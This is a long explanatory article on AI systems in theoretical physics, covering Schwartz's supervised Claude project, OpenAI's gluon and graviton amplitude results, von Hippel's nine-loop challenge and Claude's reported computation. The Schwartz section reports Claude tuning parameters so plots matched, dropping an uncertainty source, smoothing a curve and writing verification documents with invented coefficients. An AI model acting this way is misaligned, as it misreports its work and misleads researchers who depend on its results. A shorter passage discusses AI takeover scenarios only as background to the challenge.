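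That is a small gain on a single integral, and the two physicists did not know whether the new rule would work for other integrals. The search also depended on a good start, and it stalled at 476 seeds when it began from an empty program. Some of the code was strange. In one program, a comment described a variable as the number of non-zero entries in a list, but the code computed the sum of the entries, and a condition on that sum reproduced the experts' rule.

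Von Hippel and Wilhelm then ran a conventional genetic algorithm, with no language model, on the quantities that the successful programs had used. It reached 88 seeds within hours on one processor, and in one run it needed only 18 generations. The language model had been most useful for showing which quantities to look at. In his April talk, Dixon said it was "still early days" after listing this paper with similar attempts by other groups.

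### A general model with a supervisor

Specialised networks and search programs need a physicist to put the problem into a suitable form first. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, tried to guide a general language model through a whole research project. He described the experiment in *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026.

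The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. The usual series of approximations breaks down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution called the Sudakov shoulder. Physicists fix this by adding up the most troublesome terms from every order of the series. Schwartz picked this problem because he was confident that he could solve it himself and could therefore check every step. It was the kind of project he would give a second-year graduate student.

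He first asked all the leading models for the complete paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through text instructions. The rules barred him from editing its files or pasting in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and within three days Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional.

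When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. In one plot, Claude had left a standard source of uncertainty out of the uncertainty band because the variation looked too large, and had then smoothed the curve. When he asked it to verify formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that were nowhere in the paper. The most serious mistake was in the central formula, which Claude had carried over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to identify this problem, but Claude then needed only one instruction to derive the correct formula.

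The field has standard cross-checks for such work, but Claude did not run them until Schwartz told it which ones to use. Each took about five minutes and exposed some mistakes. Having GPT and Gemini check the calculations also helped, although all three models missed the same terms in a few places.

The project took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student, though neither figure was tested. He rated the model at the level of a second-year graduate student. He thought it most lacked taste, a sense of which research directions might be productive.

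### One gluon with negative helicity

OpenAI's best-known result in the field, from February 2026, concerned tree amplitudes, which have no loops. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied the case with exactly one negative-helicity gluon, where the amplitude vanishes for ordinary momenta.

In the usual argument, each of the $n$ gluons contributes a polarization vector to the calculation. The amplitude is a number, so each polarization vector must be multiplied by another vector, either a second polarization vector or a momentum. With one negative gluon, physicists can write the polarization vectors so that the product of any two is zero. A nonzero term must then pair every polarization vector with a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most $n-2$ momenta for the $n$ vectors, so every diagram is zero.

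But that choice is not always available. The Parke–Taylor formula for two negative gluons contains angle brackets $\langle ij\rangle$. There are also square brackets $[ij]$, and the two are related by

$$(p_i+p_j)^2 = \langle ij\rangle\,[ij]$$

If gluon 1 is the negative-helicity gluon, the convenient choice of polarization vectors puts brackets such as $\langle 12\rangle$ and $\langle 13\rangle$ in denominators, so that choice fails when these brackets are zero. In what the paper calls the half-collinear regime, all the angle brackets vanish but the square brackets need not. This requires complex momenta, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, because for real momenta in ordinary spacetime the two kinds of bracket are equal in size and vanish together. Colliders therefore cannot measure such an amplitude. Physicists already knew one example, the three-gluon amplitude.

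Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected that there were more. Guevara found a very complicated expression for them, which the three could not simplify. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, they had tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and Strominger said it "just fumbled". He tried again early in 2026 at the invitation of Alex Lupsasca, a former student of his who had joined OpenAI.

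After one strips off some standard factors, the amplitude depends only on signs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the sign of $[ij]$, which is either $1$ or $-1$. The physicists had worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. The first two are short:

$$A_3 = s_{12}, \qquad A_4 = \tfrac12\left(s_{23}s_{41} + s_{12}s_{34}\right)$$

With five gluons there are eight terms, and with six there are 32. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) credits the next step to GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that the public could also use. It simplified these expressions for the case in which the negative gluon comes in and all the others go out. There the four-gluon amplitude becomes a product,

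$$A_4 = \tfrac14\,(s_{12}+s_{23})(s_{34}+s_{41})$$

and the amplitudes for five and six gluons turn into similar products. From these the model conjectured a formula for any number of gluons:

$$A_n = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(s_{m,m+1} + s_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

Here $s_{1,2\cdots m}$ is the sign of the bracket between gluon 1 and the sum of gluons 2 to $m$. Each factor is $2$, $0$ or $-2$, so the amplitude is always $1$, $0$ or $-1$.

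An internal OpenAI system based on GPT-5.2 then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, found the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, which gives the same result as adding up Feynman diagrams but builds the amplitude from pieces with fewer gluons. In this special case, any piece that combines two or more of the outgoing gluons vanishes. Only one term remains, and rewriting it with signs gives the formula.

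The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion and tested it against conditions that are hard to see in the formula. One was Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes how the amplitude must behave as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. Others relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a later paper by other theorists, shows that these amplitudes vanish in general and cites the half-collinear results as an exception.

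The same five authors published a sequel in March about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) say only that the models "played a significant role at all stages". But this time OpenAI released a transcript. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the gravitational version. The model found one using a theorem about counting trees in networks, and drafted a paper. Most of the time between the two papers went into checking and writing up.

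Jakub Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, lists the prompts from the transcript, many as short as "go ahead" and "yes please do that". Krys saw basically no strong steering in them. That is a little generous, since one prompt told the model to use the tree theorem, although the theorem may have first appeared in the model's output, and another suggested looking for a simpler case by ordering certain variables.

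### A student's work or a discovery

In a post of 13 March on 4 gravitons, von Hippel considered how impressive the gluon paper was. He expected that most students could simplify the expressions worked out by hand using standard software, perhaps after a couple of weeks of floundering. He thought that guessing the general formula from the simplified cases was easy and that most of the proof was not very difficult either. The proof's opening interested him because it used time-ordered perturbation theory, an old-fashioned technique that none of the authors was known for using regularly. A student who used it would have shown initiative, having had to learn it from someone other than their supervisor. Von Hippel did not find it impressive in the same way from a language model, which has no single supervisor and was trained on papers from all over the field, but he thought such a model could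 be useful to specialists who rarely look outside their own area.

He concluded that the 12-hour run had produced roughly what an unusually bright student could contribute in a project of several months. In such projects, senior researchers notice something odd and get a messy result, and someone younger cleans it up and generalizes it. Guevara had played much the same junior role when von Hippel helped mentor him during his master's degree. In his August challenge, von Hippel still referred to "student-level results".

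He made clear that this judgement rested on incomplete evidence. OpenAI had published neither the prompts nor the output for the gluon paper, so outsiders could not tell how much guidance the system had received, whether it had succeeded on the first attempt, or what the run had cost. He did not think the authors were hiding anything, since physics papers rarely record who did what, but he called that custom "entirely inappropriate for a paper showcasing emerging technologies". Without the prompts, he could not say whether he had learned anything new from the result about how far the technology might go.

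Under the post, a commenter named Vasily Sotnikov objected to how the authors had presented the physics. He argued that anyone who works with such amplitudes should hardly be surprised that they can be nonzero for complex momenta, since the three-gluon amplitude exists for essentially the same reason. He thought the formula deserved credit, but the suggestion that everyone had been wrong for decades did not. Von Hippel replied that probably few people had thought the question through, and that this was reason enough for a paper.

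Two of the paper's authors rated the AI's part more highly. Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that it was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". Strominger called the result "incredible" and was not sure that he could have solved the problem without unlimited time. He said his team might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have found it. Lupsasca works for OpenAI and both men co-wrote the paper, so they are not neutral judges, but Strominger knows how long his team had been stuck. In a comment that OpenAI published with the result, Nima Arkani-Hamed said he had long suspected that computers could take over the search for simple formulas, and that this problem seemed especially well suited to that approach.

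Krys had no part in the paper and had finished a doctorate on amplitudes of this kind two years earlier. He disagreed with von Hippel mainly about how hard the work was. He thought the simplifications took skill, even with software to do the algebra. He put his own chance of finding the proof without strong help at less than 5 per cent, and doubted that most of his fellow students would have done better. He called the result his personal "Move 37", after the move with which the program AlphaGo astonished professional Go players in 2016. The two specialists may disagree less than their tone suggests, because von Hippel's comparison was with an unusually bright student, and both were guessing what the prompts were.

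Krys credited the original idea, that the textbook argument might have a gap, to the physicists alone. To test whether a model could have found the gap, he gave the argument to Claude Opus 4.6 with web search switched off. When he asked neutrally whether the argument had exceptions, the model never considered special momenta. It found the half-collinear case only after he told it that the argument failed in a specific kinematic regime and asked which one, and in what kind of spacetime.

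## The August 2026 challenge and its argument

The idea of measuring AI by a nine-loop calculation came from Lancefest, a workshop in honour of Lance Dixon at the University of Edinburgh in June 2026. Anastasia Volovich of Brown University, one of the four researchers who brought the symbol into the subject in 2010, proposed the calculation in a talk there as a benchmark, or "challenge", for judging any "AI takeover". Von Hippel did not mention her in his August post, but he credited her talk and other discussions at the workshop in a note at the end of his September post on 4 gravitons, once she had confirmed that she did not mind. Volovich was speaking to physicists, as Dixon had been when he showed his own challenge slide in April. Von Hippel wrote for a wider public and added an argument for why people with no interest in amplitudes should care about the outcome.

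### A joke and an argument

Von Hippel's post on 4 gravitons opens with a joke about experts. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Go players could say that their game was too complex for a machine, until AlphaGo proved them wrong. When AlphaFold overtook human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins, scientists in other fields could reply that it had learned from a large amount of carefully labelled data, which they lacked. Then language models began to produce mathematics that impressed mathematicians. Experts now argue over whether AI can do more than find counterexamples and solve puzzles, and whether it can handle fields less tidy than mathematics. Von Hippel observed that scholars seem to be sceptical until AI gets to their own field. Knowing that he might be proved wrong in the same way, he wrote that his old field was special and that he would really start to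 worry when AI did something meaningful there.

Each earlier group of sceptics had a reason why its field was different, and von Hippel's was computing power. He thinks AI in science is better measured by what its ideas accomplish than by whether it can have new ones, which is the question most people debate. He thinks the most important accomplishment, for anyone wondering how frightened to be, would be something that had seemed to need too much computing power.

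Critics have long dismissed the most frightening predictions about AI on the grounds that they would require too much computing power. Examples include an AI designing self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, or manipulating people irresistibly by simulating their minds. Both seem to need more computers than anyone can build, so an AI could do them only by finding a way around the computation. High-loop amplitudes are similarly hard to compute because the work grows so quickly with each added loop. Von Hippel claimed that physicists could in principle solve the problems on his list with known methods, given a lot more computing power. An AI that solved one with an academic's resources would therefore show that "a computational limit everyone expected to be a problem doesn't actually matter".

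He named two problems: calculating the nine-loop amplitude and determining whether a theory called N=8 supergravity diverges at seven loops. He would also accept a calculation in gravitational-wave or collider physics that went one loop beyond the state of the art.

### Infinities in supergravity

Physicists who treat gravity like the other forces, with diagrams and loops, run into ultraviolet divergences, infinities that come from very high momenta in the loops. They can cancel a divergence with a counterterm, an extra term in the theory's equations, but then they have to measure that term's strength in an experiment. A theory with only a few counterterms still makes predictions. Gravity appears to need infinitely many, and von Hippel explains in *The Road to Seven-Loop Supergravity* (2017) that such a theory predicts nothing.

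The trouble comes from the units of Newton's constant, which measures the strength of gravity. In *The Ultraviolet Problem in Supergravity*, Bossard and Stelle (2025) count the powers of momentum in a divergence at $L$ loops in $D$ spacetime dimensions:

$$\Delta = (D-2)L + 2$$

In four dimensions this gives 4 at one loop, 6 at two and 8 at three, so each loop order can require a new kind of counterterm. Einstein's theory without matter diverges starting at two loops, according to *N=8 Supergravity, and beyond* (2024).

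Supergravity theories add particles that supersymmetry relates to the graviton. N=8 supergravity has the most supersymmetry possible in four dimensions. Supersymmetry rules out the two-loop counterterm, but the consensus in the early 1980s was that it allowed a three-loop one. Direct calculations later showed that N=8 supergravity is finite at three and four loops.

Physicists can do such calculations because of a link between gravity and Yang-Mills theory, the double copy. They write a Yang-Mills amplitude as a sum over diagrams. Each diagram $j$ contributes a colour factor $c_j$, a numerator $n_j$ that depends on momenta and spins, and a denominator $D_j$. The colour factors of certain sets of three diagrams add up to zero. If the numerators of the same diagrams also add up to zero, then replacing each colour factor with a second copy of the numerator gives a gravity amplitude:

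$$\sum_j \frac{n_j\,c_j}{D_j}\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_j \frac{n_j^2}{D_j}$$

Here the formula leaves out the integrals over loop momenta and some constant factors. Starting from N=4 super Yang-Mills gives N=8 supergravity.

The two theories also seemed to have similar divergences. Physicists can repeat a calculation in a different number of dimensions, $D$, even a fractional one, because $D$ enters the formulas as an ordinary number. Divergences get worse as $D$ increases, and the lowest $D$ at which they appear is called the critical dimension. *Ultraviolet Properties of N = 8 Supergravity at Five Loops* (Bern, Carrasco and colleagues, 2018) lists the critical dimensions found by direct calculation.

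| Theory | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N=4 super Yang-Mills | 8 | 7 | 6 | 11/2 | 26/5 | 5 |
| N=8 supergravity | 8 | 7 | 6 | 11/2 | 24/5 | not calculated |

From two loops on, the Yang-Mills values follow $D_c = 4 + 6/L$, which is always above four. If supergravity had followed the same formula, it would have been finite in four dimensions at every loop order. In 2017, von Hippel thought this might remove the infinities of quantum gravity, at least loop by loop, without string theory.

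He had a personal interest in the question. When he started graduate school, his supervisor told him that his first project, a cumbersome numerical calculation, would prepare him for the seven-loop problem. He named his blog "4 gravitons and a grad student" after the four-graviton interaction in that problem. But the researchers ahead of him got stuck at five loops because they could not find numerators that had the properties the double copy needs and also gave the correct amplitude. Dropping too many of their assumptions would have left a guess so general that it might have taken months of computer time to solve.

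They eventually found that they could start from numerators that broke the rule and use the size of each violation to calculate a correction. The final step of the five-loop calculation was to solve a system of about 3.7 million linear relations among 845,323 distinct integrals. Bern and colleagues did this with arithmetic modulo primes, which the bootstrap also uses. Only two integrals remained in the answer, and both are positive, so they cannot cancel and the theory diverges in 24/5 dimensions. Supergravity is therefore worse behaved at five loops than N=4 super Yang-Mills.

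This result matters for seven loops because it concerns the same counterterm. N=8 supergravity has a further symmetry, a duality symmetry called $E_{7(7)}$, and no counterterm below seven loops satisfies both this and supersymmetry. The first candidate, $D^8R^4$, contains four powers of the curvature $R$ and eight derivatives. The curvature itself contains two derivatives, so the total is 16 powers of momentum. The formula for $\Delta$ gives 16 for seven loops in four dimensions and also for five loops in 24/5 dimensions:

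$$(4-2)\times 7+2 \;=\; \left(\tfrac{24}{5}-2\right)\times 5+2 \;=\; 16$$

Even so, Bern and colleagues warn that a divergence in one spacetime dimension does not imply a divergence in another. Symmetry allows a counterterm at three loops in N=4 supergravity and at four loops in N=5 supergravity, yet direct calculations found no divergence in either case. In general, the first allowed counterterm appears at $N-1$ loops. Bossard and Stelle extrapolate that N=8 supergravity may be finite at seven loops. They know of no symmetry that would keep it finite at eight, and N=4 supergravity does diverge at four loops, one order after its first allowed counterterm. *Supergravity amplitudes, the double copy and ultraviolet behavior*, a 2023 review, suggests that this divergence may come from an anomaly (the breaking of a symmetry by quantum effects) that is absent in N=5 supergravity. So a finite result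 at seven loops would not prove that N=8 supergravity is finite at every loop order.

The review lists the seven-loop divergence as unknown. *Pure spinor indications of ultraviolet finiteness in D=4 maximal supergravity* (2015) argued that the divergence is absent, but *Surprising one-loop finiteness of 6D half-maximal supergravities* (2025) still describes the behaviour of such theories in four dimensions as unsettled. Calculations with more particles have reached fewer loops. In the month of von Hippel's challenge, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) published *Three-Loop Five-Point CK-Dual Amplitudes and UV Structure in N=4 SYM and N=8 SUGRA*, which covers five particles at three loops.

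### One more loop for black holes and colliders

To study gravitational waves, physicists treat two black holes as heavy particles that exchange gravitons and scatter off each other. Each loop adds a power of Newton's constant, and the four-loop frontier corresponds to the fifth power. Zvi Bern gave the closing talk at the Amplitudes 2026 conference on this frontier. According to von Hippel's report on 4 gravitons, physicists had calculated some parts of it, but others depended on integrals that publicly available programs could not handle. The answers involve functions more complicated than the nested integrals of the six-particle amplitude. Bern wanted methods that would not need supercomputers, because calculations will need still more loops to include effects such as the deformation of neutron stars.

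Von Hippel's phrase about getting a loop past the state of the art is hard to apply here, because the four-loop results were incomplete. Another speaker, Giulia Isabella, could get certain six-loop contributions from a wave equation. So an AI could go beyond four loops in a special case without helping with the integrals that were holding up the main calculation.

The number of loops theorists can calculate for collider physics also depends on the process. At the conference, Yang Zhang reported progress on two-loop amplitudes with six particles and three-loop amplitudes with five, for massless particles in the planar limit. Amplitudes with massive particles involve harder functions. Thomas Gehrmann estimated that predictions accurate to one per cent would need three loops. He said they would also need better calculations of extra emitted particles and better knowledge of how a proton's constituents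 share its momentum. Another loop would therefore be an advance for theorists but would not by itself give experimenters the precision they want.

### How far the argument holds

Von Hippel's claim that known methods and more computing power would be enough is weakest for supergravity. At five loops, the main obstacle was finding a usable form of the amplitude. Once Bern and colleagues had one, they described the large system of equations as straightforward to solve. Alex Edison, who worked on that calculation, writes in *The Road to Seven Loops in N=8 SUGRA* that the rest of the way "can't be conquered just by 'computing harder'" and needs insights from physics. His slides list 1,144,595 consistency conditions, called cuts, for the six-loop amplitude, and seven loops would be harder still. Von Hippel could reply that a general enough guess and a big enough computer would get there eventually.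 That may be true in principle, but researchers were not just waiting for more computing power.

A shortcut may also avoid most of the computation. The two integrals in the five-loop answer correspond to a cube with coefficient 1/48 and a second diagram with coefficient 1/16. Removing a line from either diagram leaves a four-loop diagram. The cube has 12 equivalent lines, which gives 12/48, or 1/4. The second diagram has eight lines of one kind and four of another, which gives 8/16 and 4/16, or 1/2 and 1/4. The three diagrams in the four-loop answer have exactly these proportions. Bern and colleagues found similar patterns at lower loops and hoped to extrapolate from them. They write in their introduction that a direct seven-loop analysis seems out of reach, but in their conclusion that these patterns and the new methods may bring seven loops within reach. The 2023 review is more cautious,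 because the known constraints do not fix the answer at higher loops.

The nine-loop amplitude fits the claim better, since Dixon and Liu had already shown how to get from a form factor to an amplitude. But the post doesn't estimate the computing power needed for nine loops. The physicists who trained transformers on symbols had expected the ordinary bootstrap to become infeasible beyond about nine loops, which suggests that nine was near the limit but not clearly past it. If an AI reached nine loops with little computing power, people may have overestimated how much was needed.

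The post also doesn't define an academic's resources. Some academics use supercomputers. One speaker at Amplitudes 2026 cited a calculation that took 100,000 processor hours, which is more than eleven years on a single processor core. It is unclear whether the computing used to run the AI model counts towards the total, or whether the much larger amount used to train it does.

Even a clear success would have precedents among human physicists. Bossard and Stelle say that ordinary Feynman diagrams would produce about $10^{30}$ terms for the five-loop supergravity amplitude, and Bern's group calculated the amplitude without them. Caron-Huot's use of the Steinmann relations had cut months of work to a week. Getting round computational limits is much of what amplitudes researchers do, so an AI that did it would have matched good specialists. That would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence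 that AI can get round such limits in general.

The step from amplitudes to molecules and minds is the most doubtful part of the argument. Shortcuts in N=4 super Yang-Mills work because the theory has so much symmetry, and they carry over poorly even to QCD. The organisers of a 2024 research programme, Dixon and Volovich among them, called the theory the "hydrogen atom" of gauge theories, and Basso (2026) reproduced their description in his Lancefest slides, *A new Origin story for scattering amplitudes*. Physicists can solve the hydrogen atom exactly because it has one electron and a lot of symmetry, but that solution does not extend to larger atoms, let alone to nanobots. AlphaFold, which von Hippel mentions only in his opening joke, is a closer precedent. It predicts a protein's final shape without simulating every step of the folding, but it learned from a large collection of known structures,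 and nobody has such a collection for self-replicating machines.

Many of the dangers people fear from AI do not depend on such simulations. In his Halloween post, *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, von Hippel himself lists attacks on key infrastructure, engineered viruses and the takeover of nuclear arsenals alongside nanotechnology and flawless manipulation. A hacker does not need to model anyone's mind to shut down a power grid. The argument from computing power therefore applies mainly to the most extreme scenarios, and failing the challenge would not have made AI safe.

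The list has strengths as a test of general ability, because von Hippel chose the problems before anyone had solved them and did not work for an AI company. By contrast, outsiders heard about the problem behind OpenAI's gluon result only after the model had succeeded. But all of von Hippel's problems reward long, exact calculation towards a goal that specialists have already set. In an earlier post on 4 gravitons, he described a string theory commentator who thinks AI is great at this kind of physics but does not expect it to show creativity or judgement about what is worth working on. That commentator could accept a nine-loop result without changing his mind. The August post also did not ask anyone to report failures, so a company could try every problem on the list and announce only the one that worked.

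## How Claude computed the nine-loop amplitude

According to Woit's *Some HEP-TH News*, Anthropic's staff first asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve, then gave it the nine-loop amplitude. This was the most promising of von Hippel's problems. Nobody had a usable form of the seven-loop supergravity amplitude to start from, and the open gravitational-wave calculations depended on integrals that public programs could not handle. The nine-loop amplitude had what von Hippel calls on 4gravitons "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers", and he adds that the answer was particularly easy to verify. Because the staff picked the most promising problem, their success is weak evidence about whether Claude could solve the others.

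### One sentence and several days

Two physicists at Anthropic, whom ITHome identifies only as Liam and Siddharth, ran the project using the model Fable 5.1 in Claude Science. In a one-sentence prompt, they asked Claude to "compute the Six-particle (hexagon) amplitude in planar N=4 SYM at nine loops", where SYM is short for super Yang-Mills. The prompt did not specify a method, a paper, a helicity arrangement or the form of the answer.

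After that they mostly told Claude to keep going. In one message, a staff member said they were going to sleep and would be away for several hours, asked for an update every four to six hours, and told Claude, "Keep working on this until I tell you to stop." Such instructions contain no physics, but they can affect the outcome, because an agent may otherwise stop at a partial result or decide that the problem is too hard.

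Claude worked for several days and wrote all the code itself. By late August the staff had told von Hippel that they had met his challenge, so the project took at most about three weeks from his post of 7 August. They contacted Dixon only after they had a result. His group therefore gave no direct guidance, though its papers set out the methods in detail.

The evidence that humans helped so little comes mainly from the staff themselves. Von Hippel has not seen the model's logs. He believed the staff because they could look up details when he asked, did not seem to be pushing a polished story, and described roughly what he would have expected Claude Science to manage. He also points out that they did not use an internal model, so other scientists will soon try similar problems and discover any exaggeration. The model was not yet public when Claude did the work, but it was by the time Anthropic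 announced the result, so his argument still holds. Woit is more guarded and writes that the calculation was "supposedly" done in one shot.

### The direct route

Claude calculated the amplitude in two ways. One was to bootstrap it directly, as Caron-Huot, Dixon, von Hippel and their colleagues had done at seven loops in 2019. Dixon and Liu had used the form factor to reach eight loops, so nine loops was two more than the direct method had reached before.

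Claude wrote the code for this route in Python and used SymPy, a free library for exact algebra. Both are general tools that a physics student can install on a laptop. ITHome compares the procedure to a sudoku.

The earlier calculations give a rough idea of the problem's size. At six loops, 3,692 candidate functions satisfied the basic conditions, and 567 remained after the physicists imposed symmetry. Both numbers had been roughly tripling with each loop. At that rate, nine loops would start with about 100,000 candidates and have about 15,000 left after symmetry. A good computer can handle a system of equations that size.

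Building the functions is harder, because the complete list that Dixon and Liu used stopped seven letters short of what nine loops need. A direct calculation also requires working out how the functions behave in each limit before the conditions there can eliminate anything. This route reportedly used the equivalent of 96 rented processors for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours, which is about a sixth as much as the supercomputer calculation that one speaker cited at Amplitudes 2026.

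### The route through the form factor

For its other route, Claude followed Dixon and Liu. It first calculated the three-gluon form factor at nine loops, which nobody had done before, and then used antipodal duality to translate the result into the six-particle amplitude. Like any bootstrap, this method used no Feynman integrals.

The first obstacle was that extending the older method to nine loops gave about 1.85 million unknowns, and the equations would not fit in the computer's memory. Numbers this large arise when physicists sew the beginnings of words to the endings, because each possible pairing can have its own unknown coefficient. For example, pairing 10,000 beginnings with 155 endings gives 1.55 million unknowns.

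A table with a row and a column for each of 1.85 million unknowns has 3.4 trillion entries, which would take up about 27 terabytes at eight bytes each. Most entries are zero at the start, and good software stores only the nonzero ones. But solving the equations fills in many of the zeros, so the size of the full table is a reasonable guide to how much memory the solution could need.

Claude reduced the number of unknowns to about 76,000 before solving the system. The same table then takes up about 46 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. In ordinary elimination, the number of steps grows as the cube of the number of unknowns, so having 24 times fewer unknowns means roughly 14,000 times fewer steps. When Dixon and Liu restored the words with $y$ letters at eight loops, the largest system they solved was not much smaller, with 58,128 unknowns.

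Symmetry accounted for part of the reduction from 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000. The three gluons can be arranged in six ways, so symmetry usually divides the number of unknowns by about six. Claude needed another factor of about four to reach 76,000. According to ITHome, it used antipodal duality to guess part of the answer in advance.

ITHome does not say which part, but one possibility follows from the duality. The duality reverses every word, so the endings of the form factor's words correspond to the beginnings of the amplitude's words. Physicists already had a complete list of the functions that can appear in those beginnings, up to eleven letters. On the surface where the duality holds, they can translate that list into rules for the last eleven letters of the form factor's words. The eight-loop form factor by itself would give such rules only for the last eight. Claude could therefore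 have used facts about the amplitude to restrict the form factor before it knew either one at nine loops.

It then imposed the physical conditions in several rounds until only one solution remained.

### Exact coefficients from several primes

As in the earlier bootstrap work, Claude worked modulo a prime to get exact answers, and it repeated the calculation with several large primes. A coefficient that physicists already know helps show why it used more than one. At five loops, the word that starts with $a$ and continues with only $f$ has the coefficient $-53{,}760$.

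Suppose a computer has worked with the small primes 101 and 103 and found the remainders 73 and 6. These fix the coefficient only up to multiples of $101\times 103 = 10{,}403$. The candidate closest to zero is $-1{,}745$, but a third prime, 107, rules it out, because $-1{,}745$ leaves a remainder of 74 and the calculation gives 61. All three remainders together fix the coefficient up to multiples of 1,113,121, and the candidate closest to zero becomes $-53{,}760$. If adding a fourth prime leaves this candidate unchanged, it is almost certainly right.

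Nine loops need much larger primes, because the coefficients have grown. The formula that Dixon showed in his April talk predicts the nine-loop coefficient of the same kind of word, an $a$ followed by seventeen $f$s:

$$c_9 = (-2)^9\,\frac{16!}{8!} = -265{,}686{,}220{,}800$$

This coefficient has twelve digits, so it is too large to recover with a single ten-digit prime. Dixon had needed only one prime of that size for a related form factor at eight loops.

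Using several primes protects against misreading a remainder, but it cannot catch a wrong physical condition or a sign mistake in the code, because the same error would occur modulo every prime.

### An answer with thirty billion terms

After the translation, the amplitude's symbol had more than 30 billion terms on the surface where the duality applies. That is about 18 times the 1.67 billion terms at eight loops, as expected from the growth between seven and eight loops. The form factor must have the same number of terms, because the duality turns each of its terms into exactly one term of the amplitude.

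Even so, almost all possible words are absent from the answer. Six letters can form about $10^{14}$ words of eighteen letters, and only about 0.03 per cent of them appear. At eight loops, the share was about 0.06 per cent.

At one byte per letter and eight per coefficient, the list would take up nearly 800 gigabytes. Physicists avoid writing out such lists. According to 4gravitons' *Hexagon Functions V* (2019), von Hippel and his collaborators had stopped storing their results in full by six loops, and even the simplified form took up 80 megabytes.

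One way to shorten a symbol is to store a function's derivatives instead of its words. The one-loop form factor has six terms, but three short entries contain all of them:

$$F^d = -(\ln b+\ln c),\qquad F^e = -(\ln a+\ln c),\qquad F^f = -(\ln a+\ln b)$$

To find the coefficient of $b\otimes d$, one looks up $F^d$, the entry for the last letter, and reads off the coefficient of $\ln b$, which is $-1$. At higher loops, the entries contain longer functions, and each has its own entries in a table for words one letter shorter. The same functions appear in many words but need to be stored only once. A program can find any coefficient by following the word's letters from right to left through the tables.

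### Which amplitude, and for which momenta

The nine-loop result is for the MHV amplitude. The harder next-to-MHV amplitude is a separate calculation. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (Dixon, Duhr and colleagues, 2026) cites a write-up of the nine-loop result, whose author is Claude, for the duality between the three-gluon form factor and the six-particle MHV amplitude.

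The figure of 30 billion terms covers only momenta on the surface $\Delta = 0$, where the duality applies. Extending the result to general momenta requires restoring the words with $y$ letters, as Dixon and Liu did at eight loops. The direct bootstrap, at least in the form that physicists had used through seven loops, does not need this step because it works with all three cross ratios from the start.

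It is less clear whether Claude also restored the constants that the symbol leaves out. ITHome counts terms of the symbol and does not mention the constants. There is indirect evidence that Claude did restore them. A second group of physicists published the symbols of the MHV amplitude through nine loops, and von Hippel calls this "most of the result" on 4gravitons. That would be an odd description if Claude had also stopped at the symbol, though he may have meant some other difference.

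The form-factor route used the duality twice, first to reduce the unknowns and then to translate the answer. Nobody had shown that the duality holds at nine loops. Dixon and colleagues explain it through a four-gluon form factor, which is related to itself by a similar duality. This form factor turns into the three-gluon form factor when two of its gluons become parallel, and into the six-particle MHV amplitude when three do. The four-gluon duality exchanges these two limits and so connects the two quantities. But physicists have checked the four-gluon duality only to about three loops, so this explanation could not guarantee that Claude's guess was right.

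As at eight loops, a wrong guess would probably have left the equations with no solution. The direct route is a better test because the published version of that method does not assume the duality. Dixon and colleagues now describe the duality as verified at nine loops "with the aid of AI". The two routes were not fully independent, because the same model wrote both programs and drew on the same literature. Still, to go unnoticed, an error would have had to affect two quite different calculations in matching ways.

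### What it cost

Several figures are in circulation, and they mostly differ in what they include.

| Reported cost | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 | Running the Python code for the direct route | ITHome |
| About $1,000 | Von Hippel's round figure for the result | 4gravitons |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | Claude's time to reach a result | *Some HEP-TH News* |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | Each of the two routes | ITHome |
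| A few thousand dollars | Both routes together | ITHome |

If one route cost $1,000 to $2,000 in total, the $100 spent on running the code was 5 to 10 per cent of that, and the rest went on the language model. This agrees with von Hippel's statement that the model accounted for 90 per cent or more of the computing cost. Two routes at this price would cost $2,000 to $4,000, the "few thousand" reported in the press.

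The $100 seems low for 16,000 processor-hours. It comes to about 0.6 cents an hour, less than large cloud companies usually charge without a discount. But even at several times that price, running the code would have cost less than running the model.

Von Hippel found it crazy that the model cost so much more than the calculation. As he sees it, Anthropic used about ten times the computer power the job would have needed with human-written code. His comparison leaves out the human's salary. Writing these programs would probably take a capable person weeks or months, and even one month at academic pay would cost more than Claude did. He also mentions applying for grants that set aside more than Claude's cost for a year's travel.

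These figures use the prices ordinary customers pay, and Anthropic's own costs may have differed. They also leave out the cost of training the model, the two staff physicists' time, and the work of checking the answer. An academic repeating the calculation would not have to pay for the training, so the price was easily affordable by the terms of von Hippel's challenge. Von Hippel had expected anyone without a great deal of computing power to need a new technique.

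### Known methods, with one possible exception

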